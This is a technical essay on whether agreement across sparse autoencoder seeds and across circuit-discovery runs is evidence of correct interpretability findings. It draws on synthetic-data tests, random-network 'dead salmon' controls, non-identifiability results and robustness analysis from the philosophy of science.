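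Reconstruction was accurate early in training. For one ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma, it preserved 0.993 of the model's predictive performance after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million. About 1,300 to 1,400 latents were active per token in these SAEs, so accurate reconstruction wasn't a demanding test. The score for automatic explanations rose from 0.703 to 0.712, while accuracy at predicting a concept from a single latent rose more, from 0.756 to 0.805. Several other scores, such as how well an SAE helps remove a spurious correlation, rose and fell with no steady trend.

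The latents themselves were far from stable. The next table shows how well each Gemma SAE's latents matched those of its 500-million-token reference. "Shared" uses Paulo and Belrose's rule. "Same partner" drops that rule's 0.7 cut-off and requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings give the same latent.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
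|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

An analyst who looked only at reconstruction could stop training at 5 million tokens and study thousands of BatchTopK latents. About one in fifty of them would appear in the fully trained SAE.

Two full-length runs might share much less than 100% of their features, and how far 28.9% falls short depends on that overlap. In Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that runs with different seeds shared 42% of their features after 8 billion tokens.

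The "same partner" column probably overstates how often two SAEs learn the same feature. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues publish, the matched latents have the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). This would almost never happen if the SAEs had independent starting weights, so the runs probably began from the same weights. Latents that started out identical and moved only a little in training can then be matched even if they didn't learn the same feature. One of those two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2 and unrelated descriptions, with the word "average" in one SAE and mathematical formatting in the other.

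It is also unclear whether the small runs lacked data or training steps. The researchers say that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once. At their batch size of 2,048, one pass through 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, while one pass through 500 million takes about 244,000. If the small runs had so few steps, their latents may have been unstable mostly because training stopped early. In either case, good scores don't establish that a particular latent would reappear in another run.

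### Penalising large weights

Training for longer seems to bring runs closer to dictionaries that the loss already favours. Most methods designed for stability instead change the loss or limit which dictionaries training can produce. This leaves fewer ways for runs to differ, even if the remaining dictionaries don't describe the model any better.

The simplest such method penalises large weights. Jedryszek and Crook first tried the L2 version on MNIST, then applied it to TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M. The decoder directions had a fixed length, so the penalty acted only on the encoder. The share of live latents that matched on both encoder and decoder rose from under 2% to about 35% at every value of $k$ they tried.

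The drawback is that about 90% of the latents collapsed, leaving only 1,699 at $k = 40$. 35% of 1,699 is roughly 600 shared latents, while 2% of 16,384 is roughly 330. The number of reproducible latents therefore perhaps doubled, and most of the rise in the percentage comes from having far fewer latents in total.

The penalty also appeared to make latents more useful for steering, in which an experimenter adds a latent's direction to the model's activations and checks whether its text changes as expected. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but the second figure excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE because they had no valid explanation. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%.

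Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features. The finding that smaller dictionaries agree more across seeds supports their view, but they leave the direct comparison to future work. If they are right, an analyst could get much of the benefit by choosing a smaller SAE.

Their starting point was also unusually low. Without the penalty, the average best cosine between runs was at most 0.32. Lim and colleagues report 0.79 for TopK SAEs at the same layer of the same model, with half as many latents and 1 billion training tokens. Better or longer training might therefore produce some of the gain without the penalty.

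### Building directions from the data

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) introduces a more restrictive method for image models, which requires each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real training activations. This stops training from choosing arbitrary directions. Ordinary TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 had a stability of about 0.5, measured by cosine similarity across four runs that differed only in seed. The paper reports that archetypal SAEs reconstruct activations as well as ordinary SAEs but are more stable, about as stable as classical dictionary-learning methods.

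The strict form of the constraint rules out some directions that an analyst might want. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so every average of activations that contains some "short" also contains some "starts with S", and an archetypal SAE couldn't have a latent for "short" alone.

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes the stability claim on the grounds that the runs shared their decoder initialisation. Runs that start from the same directions and don't move far will end up alike, so their similarity doesn't show whether training would make runs with different starting points converge.

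The other objection is that cosine similarity makes directions look alike if they all stay close to the average activation. Suppose the average activation has length 3, and two runs each add a deviation of length 1, perpendicular to the average and to each other. The deviations have nothing in common, but the cosine between the two resulting directions is $9/10 = 0.9$. Any method that keeps its directions near the average would pass a 0.7 threshold in this way.

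The critique's argument about stability is convincing but limited, and it leaves open whether the archetypal constraint has other benefits. Testing this method requires different starting directions in each run and a baseline for how similar directions near the average would be by chance.

### Combining several SAEs

Averaging is the usual remedy for noise, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies it to SAEs. The method it calls naive bagging trains $J$ SAEs from different starting weights on the same data and averages their reconstructions:

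$$\hat{x}_{\text{ens}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \hat{x}^{(j)}$$

where $\hat{x}^{(j)}$ is the reconstruction from the $j$-th SAE. Classical bagging would also give each SAE its own bootstrap sample, but storing resampled versions of such large datasets is impractical.

Averaging the reconstructions removes noise from them but leaves the features unchanged. Each reconstruction is a sum over one SAE's latents, so the average equals the output of one large SAE that contains the latents from all $J$ runs, with each latent's contribution scaled by $1/J$. The ensemble, like a pool of latents from several runs, therefore can't show which way of dividing a region is right. An ensemble of five also takes five times as much compute to train as a single SAE and gives the analyst five times as many latents to interpret.

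An ensemble can look more stable than its members. A latent with a 50% chance of recurring in any new run has a 97% chance ($1 - 0.5^5$) of recurring in at least one of five new runs. For a latent with a 5% chance, the figure rises to only 23%. Nearest-neighbour agreement between two ensembles would therefore be high for moderately common latents, mostly because each ensemble includes more runs in which they could appear. Ensembling misses fewer meaningful latents, but it doesn't make any individual run more reliable.

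### Training SAEs to agree

The most direct way to raise agreement between SAEs is to include it in the loss. Jedryszek and Crook describe Mutual Feature Regularization, a 2024 method from Marks and colleagues that trains two or more SAEs in parallel and encourages them to converge on similar features. The idea is that a feature that appears in several runs is more likely to be real. Paulo and Belrose note that TopK SAEs improved when two were trained together this way, and suggest that such SAEs may not be well aligned by default.

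The added term could suppress noise by discouraging directions that one SAE learns by accident and that don't help the other, while keeping directions that help both. But it also rewards agreement on arbitrary choices. In the earlier example, a second run replaced three perpendicular latents with three others spanning the same space. Two SAEs trained together could match perfectly on one set, while another pair could match perfectly on the other.

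Training therefore builds in agreement within a pair, which may or may not be evidence about the model. A better test is to train two pairs independently and compare an SAE from one with an SAE from the other. If the method removes noise, agreement should rise between the pairs as well as within them.

A related method trains SAEs one after another, keeping the latents that contribute most to the model's predictions and carrying them into the next round with their encoder directions frozen. Jedryszek and Crook report that 197 latents out of 65,000 persisted across the rounds. This persistence is partly a result of the procedure, because each round inherits frozen directions. Testing the latents' stability would require comparing them with those from a second sequence started from new weights.

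## Whether stable findings are more often correct

Stability is easy to measure because analysts do not need to know the right answer, but this also makes agreement between runs hard to interpret. The value of agreement as evidence depends on how often stable findings are correct, and researchers can check this only where they already know the answer. They have tried to do so with artificial data, networks built to contain a particular circuit, and random networks that have learned nothing.

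### Low variance and accuracy

Suppose a method always returns the 200 edges of GPT-2 small with the largest weights, whatever the prompts. Its Jaccard index is 1 for every bootstrap resample, new dataset and paraphrase. If the correct circuit also has 200 edges, and weight size is unrelated to the task, the method finds about one correct edge.

EAP gives every edge a score of zero when the output metric is KL divergence. Software that breaks ties by an edge's position in a list would then return the same circuit on every run, even though the scores give no reason to choose that circuit over another.

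For an estimated edge score $\hat{\mu}_e$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{\mu}_e - \mu_e)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mu}_e] - \mu_e\right)^2 + \text{Var}(\hat{\mu}_e)$$

The first part, the squared bias, stays the same when the analyst repeats the search, so repeats on new prompts estimate only the variance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical practice in the field, likewise treats variation across seeds and datasets as only one kind of failure. A method with no such variation can still be limited to explanations that all fit badly, or measure something other than what the researcher claims.

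Disagreement is more informative than agreement. One minus the Jaccard index is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so two circuits that are far apart can't both be close to the correct circuit $T$. For circuits $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{J(A,T) + J(B,T)}{2} \leq \frac{1 + J(A,B)}{2}$$

The bootstrap circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small had a mean pairwise index of 0.67, so if there is a single correct circuit, their average index with it is at most about 0.84. When two runs agree perfectly, this upper limit is 1, and their index with the correct circuit could have any value.

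### Recovering a known dictionary

Researchers can test whether SAE training recovers a known dictionary by generating activations from it. Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in an eight-dimensional space as the true dictionary. They made 50,000 data points, each the sum of three of these directions with random positive or negative strengths, and trained 16-latent SAEs from five seeds. They used the same matching formula to measure agreement between two trained dictionaries (PW-MCC) and a trained dictionary's recovery of the true one (GT-MCC).

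TopK SAEs had a recovery score of 0.97, and standard L1 SAEs scored 0.63. For both designs, agreement between runs followed recovery during training and ended at a similar value. Song and colleagues conclude that agreement can be used as a proxy for recovery when the true dictionary is unknown.

The result is less impressive given the scale of these scores. Eight dimensions leave little room for directions to differ, so two sets of 16 random directions would score roughly 0.6 with the same matching, and the L1 SAEs did hardly better than that. They were also at a disadvantage because a ReLU latent can't represent a negative strength. The experiment shows that the two measures agree when recovery is almost complete and when it has almost entirely failed.

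A theorem explains the success at the top end. If every combination of at most $k$ latents gives a different activation, and the data are rich enough, then any two dictionaries that reconstruct all the data exactly with at most $k$ active latents must be the same, apart from the order and scaling of their latents. The true dictionary is one such dictionary, so dictionaries that meet these conditions both agree with each other and recover the true one. For $n$ latents, the theorem uses $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ data points. That is 940,800 for the tiny experiment, which had only 50,000, so fewer may be enough in practice. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and 20 active, it is about $10^{133}$. Exact reconstruction is the harder condition to meet, because SAEs trained on language models always leave some error.

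### When the dictionary has the wrong size

Agreement and recovery diverge when the SAE has more or fewer latents than there are true features. Song and colleagues tested both cases with TopK SAEs. For the last two rows of the table, they also sorted the true features into equal groups.

| True features | Latents | Recovery (GT-MCC) | Agreement (PW-MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
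| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 800, in one group | 80 | 0.742 | 0.621 |
| 800, in 100 groups | 80 | 0.746 | 0.665 |

With twice as many latents as features, the SAE recovered the dictionary well but agreed less with other runs. Song and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to several latents matching the same feature well, so different runs learn different near-copies of it. The formula also lowers agreement relative to recovery, because recovery counts only the 80 best-matched latents while agreement averages over all 160. If 80 latents agreed at 0.95 and the other 80 at 0.59, the average would be 0.77.

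This experiment also comes closest to testing whether the stable latents are the correct ones. Song and colleagues took the 80 latents that matched true features and checked how many were also among the 80 that best matched another run. Choosing latents at random would give an overlap of half. The overlap rose during training but never became complete.

The last two rows suggest that agreement can be misleading when used to compare setups. Agreement rose steadily with the number of groups, while recovery stayed at about 0.74. In the final row, each group contains eight features, and each data point combines all eight features from one group. If the strengths are Gaussian, as in the first experiment, many different sets of eight directions fit a group's data equally well, so no method could identify the true set. The runs still agreed most in this row.

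Recovery was also poor in both rows. In the 20-dimensional space used here, 80 random directions would score about 0.67 against 800 true ones, because with so many true directions, one always lies near each random direction. A score of 0.74 is only slightly better than that.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a harder test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

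Two runs that each recover 99.9% of a dictionary will almost certainly agree. The 43% case is closer to what an analyst faces, and in that case recovery depends on how often a feature occurs. Agreement between runs also depends on frequency, both in Song and colleagues' artificial data and in language models. In data like these, a latent that recurs is therefore more likely to be correct, partly because recurring latents tend to represent common features. The comparison can't show whether recurrence is further evidence of correctness once the analyst knows how often a latent is active.

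*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a larger testbed, a synthetic model with 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies and some much more common than others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this model to check whether popular SAE scores, such as sparse probing, track true quality. An analyst could test agreement between seeds in the same way, by grouping latents by activation frequency and checking whether, within each group, those that recur across seeds match true features more often than the others.

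### Features that share a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to test their idea that unstable latents are different ways of dividing the same region. They built a dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features.

TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, and their latents reappeared in nearly every run. Latents matched to the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and resembled the true features less. The space spanned by these latents was more similar between runs than chance would predict. Stability separates correct latents from incorrect ones here, but the data contain only two kinds of feature, chosen to behave differently.

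However, rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation. A cosine threshold of 0.7 accepts any direction within about 46 degrees, a quarter of the circle. If each run placed 20 latents at random angles in the plane, nearly every latent would match one in every other run by chance. Since the observed rate is about 0.25, many of these latents probably point partly out of the plane or are hardly used, and the runs recover the shared plane only approximately.

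The SAE's errors contain some information about the individual features. Suppose an activation contains one feature from the plane, and the SAE represents it with one unstable latent. Subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from the activation and adding back that latent's contribution gives roughly the true feature. Gerasimov and colleagues collected many such vectors, grouped them with k-means, and replaced the unstable latents with the group averages. The new directions matched the true features much better. The procedure requires knowing how many features the plane contains, and it didn't improve reconstruction, even after retraining the encoder. But it shows that the data can contain enough information to identify individual features even when the latents are unstable.

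### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers need a network with a known circuit to test circuit discovery. The Tracr compiler provides one by turning a short program directly into transformer weights. One example, from Miller and colleagues, computes the proportion of "x" characters. However, compiled weights differ from trained ones, so a search method might do well on compiled networks and badly on trained ones.

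*InterpBench* (2024) addresses this by training ordinary transformers to follow compiled programs. During training, researchers copy an internal activation from one input's run into another's and require the network's output to change as the program's would if they swapped the corresponding variable. The networks also have extra attention heads that the researchers deliberately left out of the circuit. The collection includes 85 networks made from Tracr programs and a six-layer network trained to implement a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

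Such networks are hard to make. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 programs to the collection. In 21 cases the trained network failed to reproduce the program, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight. Known-circuit benchmarks therefore favour algorithms that are easy to train into a small transformer.

The evidence so far doesn't show whether stable circuits are more often correct. Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Mahale measured how much circuits vary, but in networks whose true circuits are unknown. The known-circuit benchmarks make it possible to measure recovery, and variation could easily be measured on the same networks. For each network, an analyst could run a search on 100 bootstrap samples and record how often each edge appears. The analyst could then calculate what share of the edges found in at least 95% of runs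 belong to the known circuit, and compare it with the share for less frequent edges.

The comparison would have to hold the number of prompts fixed. More prompts usually improve both stability and recovery, so the two would be correlated in a study that mixed small and large samples, even if stability didn't help in choosing between methods.

A positive result would also apply mainly to sampling noise. The training procedure gives these networks one intended circuit and is designed to keep other components from affecting the output. Real networks may have several routes to the same answer, as with the backup name movers in IOI. Even a known circuit is correct only for a particular ablation, as Miller and colleagues' compiled network showed.

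### Networks with nothing to find

A complementary control, called "dead salmon", runs a method where there is no learned mechanism. It is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many regions at once.

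Interpretability methods can produce similar artefacts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had reconstruction and automatic explanation scores similar to those of SAEs from trained models. A random network's activations still carry information about the input text, so latents can respond to it. An explanation may therefore accurately describe which text activates a latent without describing anything the network learned.

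Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the SAE's decoder directions at random values and trained the rest on Gemma-2-2B. In one setting, the best single latent predicted a labelled concept with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in a fully trained SAE. A looser version let each decoder direction move, but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more. This version scored 0.88 for automatic explanations, against 0.90 for full training.

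Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds should reveal the frozen decoder, because their directions would be unrelated and their decoders would match only at chance level. The comparison would miss the problem if both runs started from the same weights, which is also the objection to the archetypal SAE results. Even with the looser constraint, two runs with the same starting weights could have an average cosine of about 0.64 if their latents moved in unrelated directions.

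At least one study has measured how well SAEs agree on a random network. Gerasimov and colleagues used an untrained GPT-2 as a control, and most latents did not recur. This is good evidence that stable latents in the trained GPT-2 depend on something learned in training. It doesn't show that they match the network's own units, because training could create structure that SAEs consistently divide up in the wrong way.

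*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns such controls into a statistical test. The analyst computes a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks, and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\{T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_b$ is the score on random network $b$. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The score could be agreement between runs, such as the mean Jaccard index, though the paper's own examples are measures of how well an explanation fits.

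The paper suggests rotating a layer's activations at random as a control that takes less compute than randomising all the weights. This would be a poor control for SAE agreement, because an SAE can learn the rotated dictionary about as consistently as the original one.

For circuits, the random-network results that the paper collects show whether a method finds an explanation, but not whether repeated searches would find the same one. Mahale's baseline doesn't show this either, since it consists of random edges rather than searches on a random network. There is reason to expect high agreement, because the average effect $\mu_e$ of patching an edge exists for a random network too, and a large enough sample will settle the ranking of edges unless some are exactly tied. A search could therefore return the same 200 edges every time from a network that can't do IOI at all. Stability under resampling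 would then show only that the sample was large enough. Evidence of a mechanism would have to come from another test, such as whether the network does the task and the circuit reproduces it.

### What carries over to real networks

The synthetic results depend on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Researchers generate the data to satisfy this assumption, but no one knows how well it describes a language model's activations. Where it roughly holds, a latent that recurs across independent seeds is a better candidate for a real feature than one that doesn't.

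Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic data give an idea of how much a match in a second run raises the chance that a latent is correct. The SAEs recovered 80 of the 100 features well, and the latents for those features recurred almost always. The other 20 latents recurred about a quarter of the time. A latent picked at random from one run has an 80% chance of being correct. If it also has a match in a second run, the chance rises to about 94%, because roughly 80 correct latents and five incorrect ones would have matches.

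That calculation depends on how often incorrect latents recur, which nobody knows for a real network. The rate could be very high for errors that lower the loss, such as those caused by allowing too few active latents. If incorrect latents recur as often as correct ones, a match in a second run doesn't change the odds that a latent is correct.

Choosing between SAE settings by their stability is riskier still. In GPT-2 small, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 62% of latents were stable in TopK SAEs with 32 active latents, and 50% in those with 80. An L1 SAE with about 62 active latents reached 81%, but it reconstructed the activations less well. Someone choosing by stability alone would pick the L1 design or the smallest number of active latents. Song and colleagues recommend trying several values of $k$ and watching agreement, but in their synthetic test of this choice they plot only recovery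 against $k$, not agreement. They also warn that an SAE with too few active latents may be consistent but incomplete. Before using stability to set $k$, a researcher would need to show, on data with known features, that agreement and recovery peak at the same value.

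## Whether agreement can choose between rival explanations

Suppose two circuits for IOI, A and B, share few edges but reproduce GPT-2 small's behaviour equally well. An analyst repeats the search with new prompts, estimators and settings, and most of the runs return A. The analyst might conclude that A is the right explanation, reasoning that faithfulness can't separate the two circuits and that so many runs would be unlikely to return A if it were an artefact of the search.

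The argument works only if the rival circuits are equally faithful, because otherwise the analyst could just pick the more faithful one. It also requires runs that would probably have returned something else if A were wrong.

### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations that fit equally well in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained tiny MLPs on logic functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then counted explanations in two ways.

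The first way starts from circuits. The researchers listed the subgraphs of a network, ran each one with everything else removed, and kept those that made no errors. For each of these circuits, they looked for every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates.

A single neuron can often be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if the analyst counts it as "on" above 0.25, and AND if the threshold is 0.75. Both interpretations fit all four input combinations, although the neurons in later layers limit which interpretations are consistent with the rest of the circuit.

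The other way is to start from an algorithm and search for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test whether a set of neurons held these values, the researchers copied the neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted.

One XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. A search that started from two candidate algorithms found another 159 placements that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

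As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The number of explanations fell as networks had to compute more functions at once, up to four. Spare capacity is probably part of the reason so many explanations tie.

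The circuit counts are somewhat higher than the number of serious rivals. The researchers required only the placements to be minimal, so a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra edge count as two. A circuit that can compute XOR by itself also may not be the one the network uses, because the test doesn't check how the rest of the network behaves without it. The swaps are a stricter test because they intervene on the network's internal states, but they still left 159 candidates. Preferring the sparsest explanation didn't single one out either.

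### Why more data doesn't break a tie

These ties don't come from a shortage of data. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, and every perfect circuit gets all of them right. If two explanations make the same prediction for every test that an analyst accepts, any result is equally probable under both, so no number of results can change the odds between them.

If an analyst can observe only the sum of two numbers, $a + b = 5$, then $a$ is non-identifiable, because no number of observations will reveal it. A fitting procedure that starts from random values might return 1.3 and 3.7 on one run and 4.1 and 0.9 on the next. If the procedure always starts with both numbers at zero and follows the slope of the squared error, it returns 2.5 and 2.5 every time, but this stability is not evidence that $a$ is 2.5.

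In their later work on variance, Méloux and colleagues describe instability as a possible symptom of non-identifiability. "Possible" is the right word, because too few prompts can also cause instability when there is only one right answer, and a fixed starting point can hide it when there are many.

Circuit discovery can hide ties between circuits in the same way. With enough prompts, runs that rank edges by their average patching effect $\mu_e$ will normally return the same top 200 edges, even if other sets of 200 would reproduce the behaviour just as well.

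### Ties in language models

Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, because even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the number of subsets of those edges has almost 10,000 digits. To move towards larger networks, Méloux and colleagues trained an MLP to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits by enumerating those in its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. But the last few layers were only three neurons wide, so the experiment doesn't show how the number of valid circuits grows with scale.

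*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In pre-trained language models from three families, it takes groups of neurons that an analyst might report as the explanation of an answer and tests every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the statistics of the prompts while keeping the task fixed, and the search returned circuits that had different edges but could replace one another. They call this phantom specialisation because the network appears to have a special circuit for each kind of input, when the search is really drawing from a set of interchangeable ones. They suggest that this non-identifiability persists in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

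Mahale also starts from non-identifiability but reports that the circuits in the multiverse study are not interchangeable. If so, a prompt-by-prompt test of fit can distinguish them, and they aren't tied in the way the argument for agreement requires. Both findings could be right, because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the prompts and Mahale varied mainly the analyst's settings.

Language models therefore do seem to contain ties, but it isn't known how many, or how often two circuits that disagree are really tied.

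### How independent the runs are

Several runs provide more evidence than one only if they could have failed independently. The Gemma Scope SAEs may not meet this condition because they all started from the same seed, so Paulo and Belrose doubt the matches that another group found between adjacent layers.

If two latents each keep a cosine of 0.9 with a shared starting direction and otherwise move in unrelated directions, their cosine with each other is about $0.9^2 = 0.81$, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.7. Adjacent layers should also share some features, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Without SAEs trained from new seeds, we cannot tell how much of the match comes from the model and how much from the starting weights.

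Circuit methods also have a lot in common. The four estimators that Méloux and colleagues compare all use gradients of the output metric and the same corrupted prompts. If those prompts remove the wrong information, all four will measure the wrong effect. In IOI, for example, corrupted prompts with three new names could lead all four to agree on edges that carry the names but don't help the model choose between them.

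Exact patching avoids EAP's reliance on gradients but uses the same corrupted prompts. Both methods score an edge while the rest of the network works normally, so either can give a low score to an edge whose function another edge could perform.

Three configurations agreed on the same 20-edge IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, but all three used EAP-IG on inputs, so their agreement is not evidence about the estimator.

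Using more varied methods makes shared errors less likely, but the methods may then answer different questions. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) argues that if the models in a social science multiverse analysis answer different questions, their distribution "has no single referent".

### What three agreeing methods are worth

A small calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose either A or B is right, and the analyst considers them equally likely. Each of three methods returns A with probability 0.8 if A is right and 0.6 if B is right. All three return A.

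If the methods are independent, the odds for A are

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.6^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.216} \approx 2.4$$

Methods are independent here if, once we know which explanation is right, knowing one method's result doesn't help us predict another's. Fully correlated methods always return the same answer, so the second and third results add no evidence to the first.

| Relation between the methods | Chance that all return A if A is right | Chance that all return A if B is right | Odds for A |
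|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.512 | 0.216 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Fully correlated | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Independent, but equally likely to return A either way | 0.512 | 0.512 | 1 to 1 |

The odds correspond to probabilities of 70%, 57% and 50% for A. The correlated methods agree more often than the independent ones, but their agreement is weaker evidence. Even with independent methods, 11 would all have to return A to raise the odds above 20 to 1.

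A majority can even point the wrong way. If two of the independent methods return A and one returns B, the odds for A are

$$\frac{0.8^2 \times 0.2}{0.6^2 \times 0.4} \approx 0.89$$

This slightly favours B. These methods tend to return A whichever explanation is right, so the result supports A only if more than about 71% of them return it. A rule that only counts votes, such as the filing criterion for regulators, doesn't correct for this bias.

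The most important number is the 0.6, the chance of returning A when A is wrong. Nobody knows this chance outside tests designed with a known answer.

Adding a second method can also provide more evidence than repeating the first. Suppose a method either works perfectly or, with probability 0.25, has a bias that makes it return explanation A whether or not A is correct. One run that returns A gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor of A, and a hundred such runs give the same odds, because a biased method would return A every time. If a second method with an independent 25% chance of the same bias also returns A, the odds rise to 16 to 1.

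### Robustness in the philosophy of science

Philosophers and scientists have debated this kind of reasoning, called robustness analysis, for decades. It goes back to *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), in which Levins asked how biologists could trust models that all contain false simplifications. He answered that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He proposed treating a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If they all lead to similar results, the result is a robust theorem.

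His main example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Two models led to this result by working out which population would be best adapted, without representing genes. A third model, which included a simple genetic system, also supported it.

Levins also describes two models that agreed for a bad reason. In the logistic equation,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r x (K - x)}{K}$$

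a population of size $x$ grows at a rate set by $r$ until it reaches the capacity $K$. From this equation, one can derive that species with a high $r$ have smaller average populations. A very different model, with many predators and prey and no fixed capacity, gives the same result. Levins traced both to a feature that nobody had intended: a high $r$ speeds up the crash of an overlarge population as well as the recovery of a small one. He also noted that extra predation, which adds $-px$ to the right-hand side, can reverse the result. The population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which increases with $r$. Two circuit methods that use the same flawed corrupted prompts could agree for a similar reason.

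Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* recounts a 1981 argument by the philosopher William Wimsatt. If each of $n$ methods of detecting a result misleads with probability $p_0$, and the methods fail independently, then all of them mislead with probability $p_0^n$. With three methods and $p_0 = 0.25$, that is less than 2%.

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), Orzack and Sober objected that Levins's procedure requires the models to share an assumption, so they cannot be independent. They also called robustness analysis a nonempirical form of confirmation, since agreement between models isn't an observation of nature. In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), Michael Weisberg replied that robust theorems can be confirmed to some degree without direct evidence. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) explains that his reply depends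 on earlier empirical support for the modelling framework.

The dispute is unresolved. *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant* (2022) supports the objection. The Event Horizon paper describes a similar dispute over whether agreement between images of a black hole makes them reliable.

The objection applies to some interpretability methods more than others. Exact patching is an experiment on the network itself, so agreement between patching runs is clearly empirical. SAEs are closer to Levins's models because the usual designs all assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Agreement between TopK and L1 SAEs therefore can't test that assumption, and Weisberg's reply would help only if there were separate evidence for the assumption.

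### Agreement that eliminates a rival

Schupbach accepts that the methods in real scientific cases are rarely independent, but he thinks independence is the wrong requirement. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of one species moving in water. He tried pollen from other plants, in case the grains' unusual shape was the cause, and saw the same motion. He also saw it in powdered minerals, which he tried in case the cause was a vital force in living matter.

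These experiments were almost identical and could have shared many errors. They were still useful because each ruled out an explanation the earlier ones had left open. By the early twentieth century, physicists had eliminated enough alternatives to conclude that the movement came from the fluid.

In Schupbach's account, another run supports a hypothesis $H$ over a rival $H'$ if the result is almost certain to recur under $H$ and almost certain not to recur under $H'$. If the result does recur, $H'$ is eliminated. How much this agreement supports $H$ depends on how plausible $H'$ was beforehand. Suppose an analyst gives 40% to $H$, 30% to $H'$ and 30% to all other hypotheses, which also predict the result. Eliminating $H'$ raises $H$ to $0.4/0.7$, or 57%. If $H'$ had started at only 2%, eliminating it would have raised $H$ to just 41%.

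The table applies this to some common reruns of circuit and SAE searches.

| What changes between runs | What agreement counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled prompts | An accident of one sample | An effect of the templates |
| Corrupted prompts | An effect of one way of removing information | An error of the estimator |
| EAP to exact patching | An error of the straight-line approximation | Redundant edges that both methods miss |
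| An SAE's starting weights | Traces of the starting directions | Errors that lower the loss in every run |
| An SAE's architecture | A side effect of one way of enforcing sparsity | A false assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions |

The middle column lists ways the search could have produced the result artificially. Agreement can help by making these artefacts less plausible. But suppose A and B are both faithful and the analyst wants to know which one the network uses. Another run helps only if the search is less likely to return A when the network uses B than when it uses A. A search that ranks edges by a fixed rule favouring A will return A in either case.

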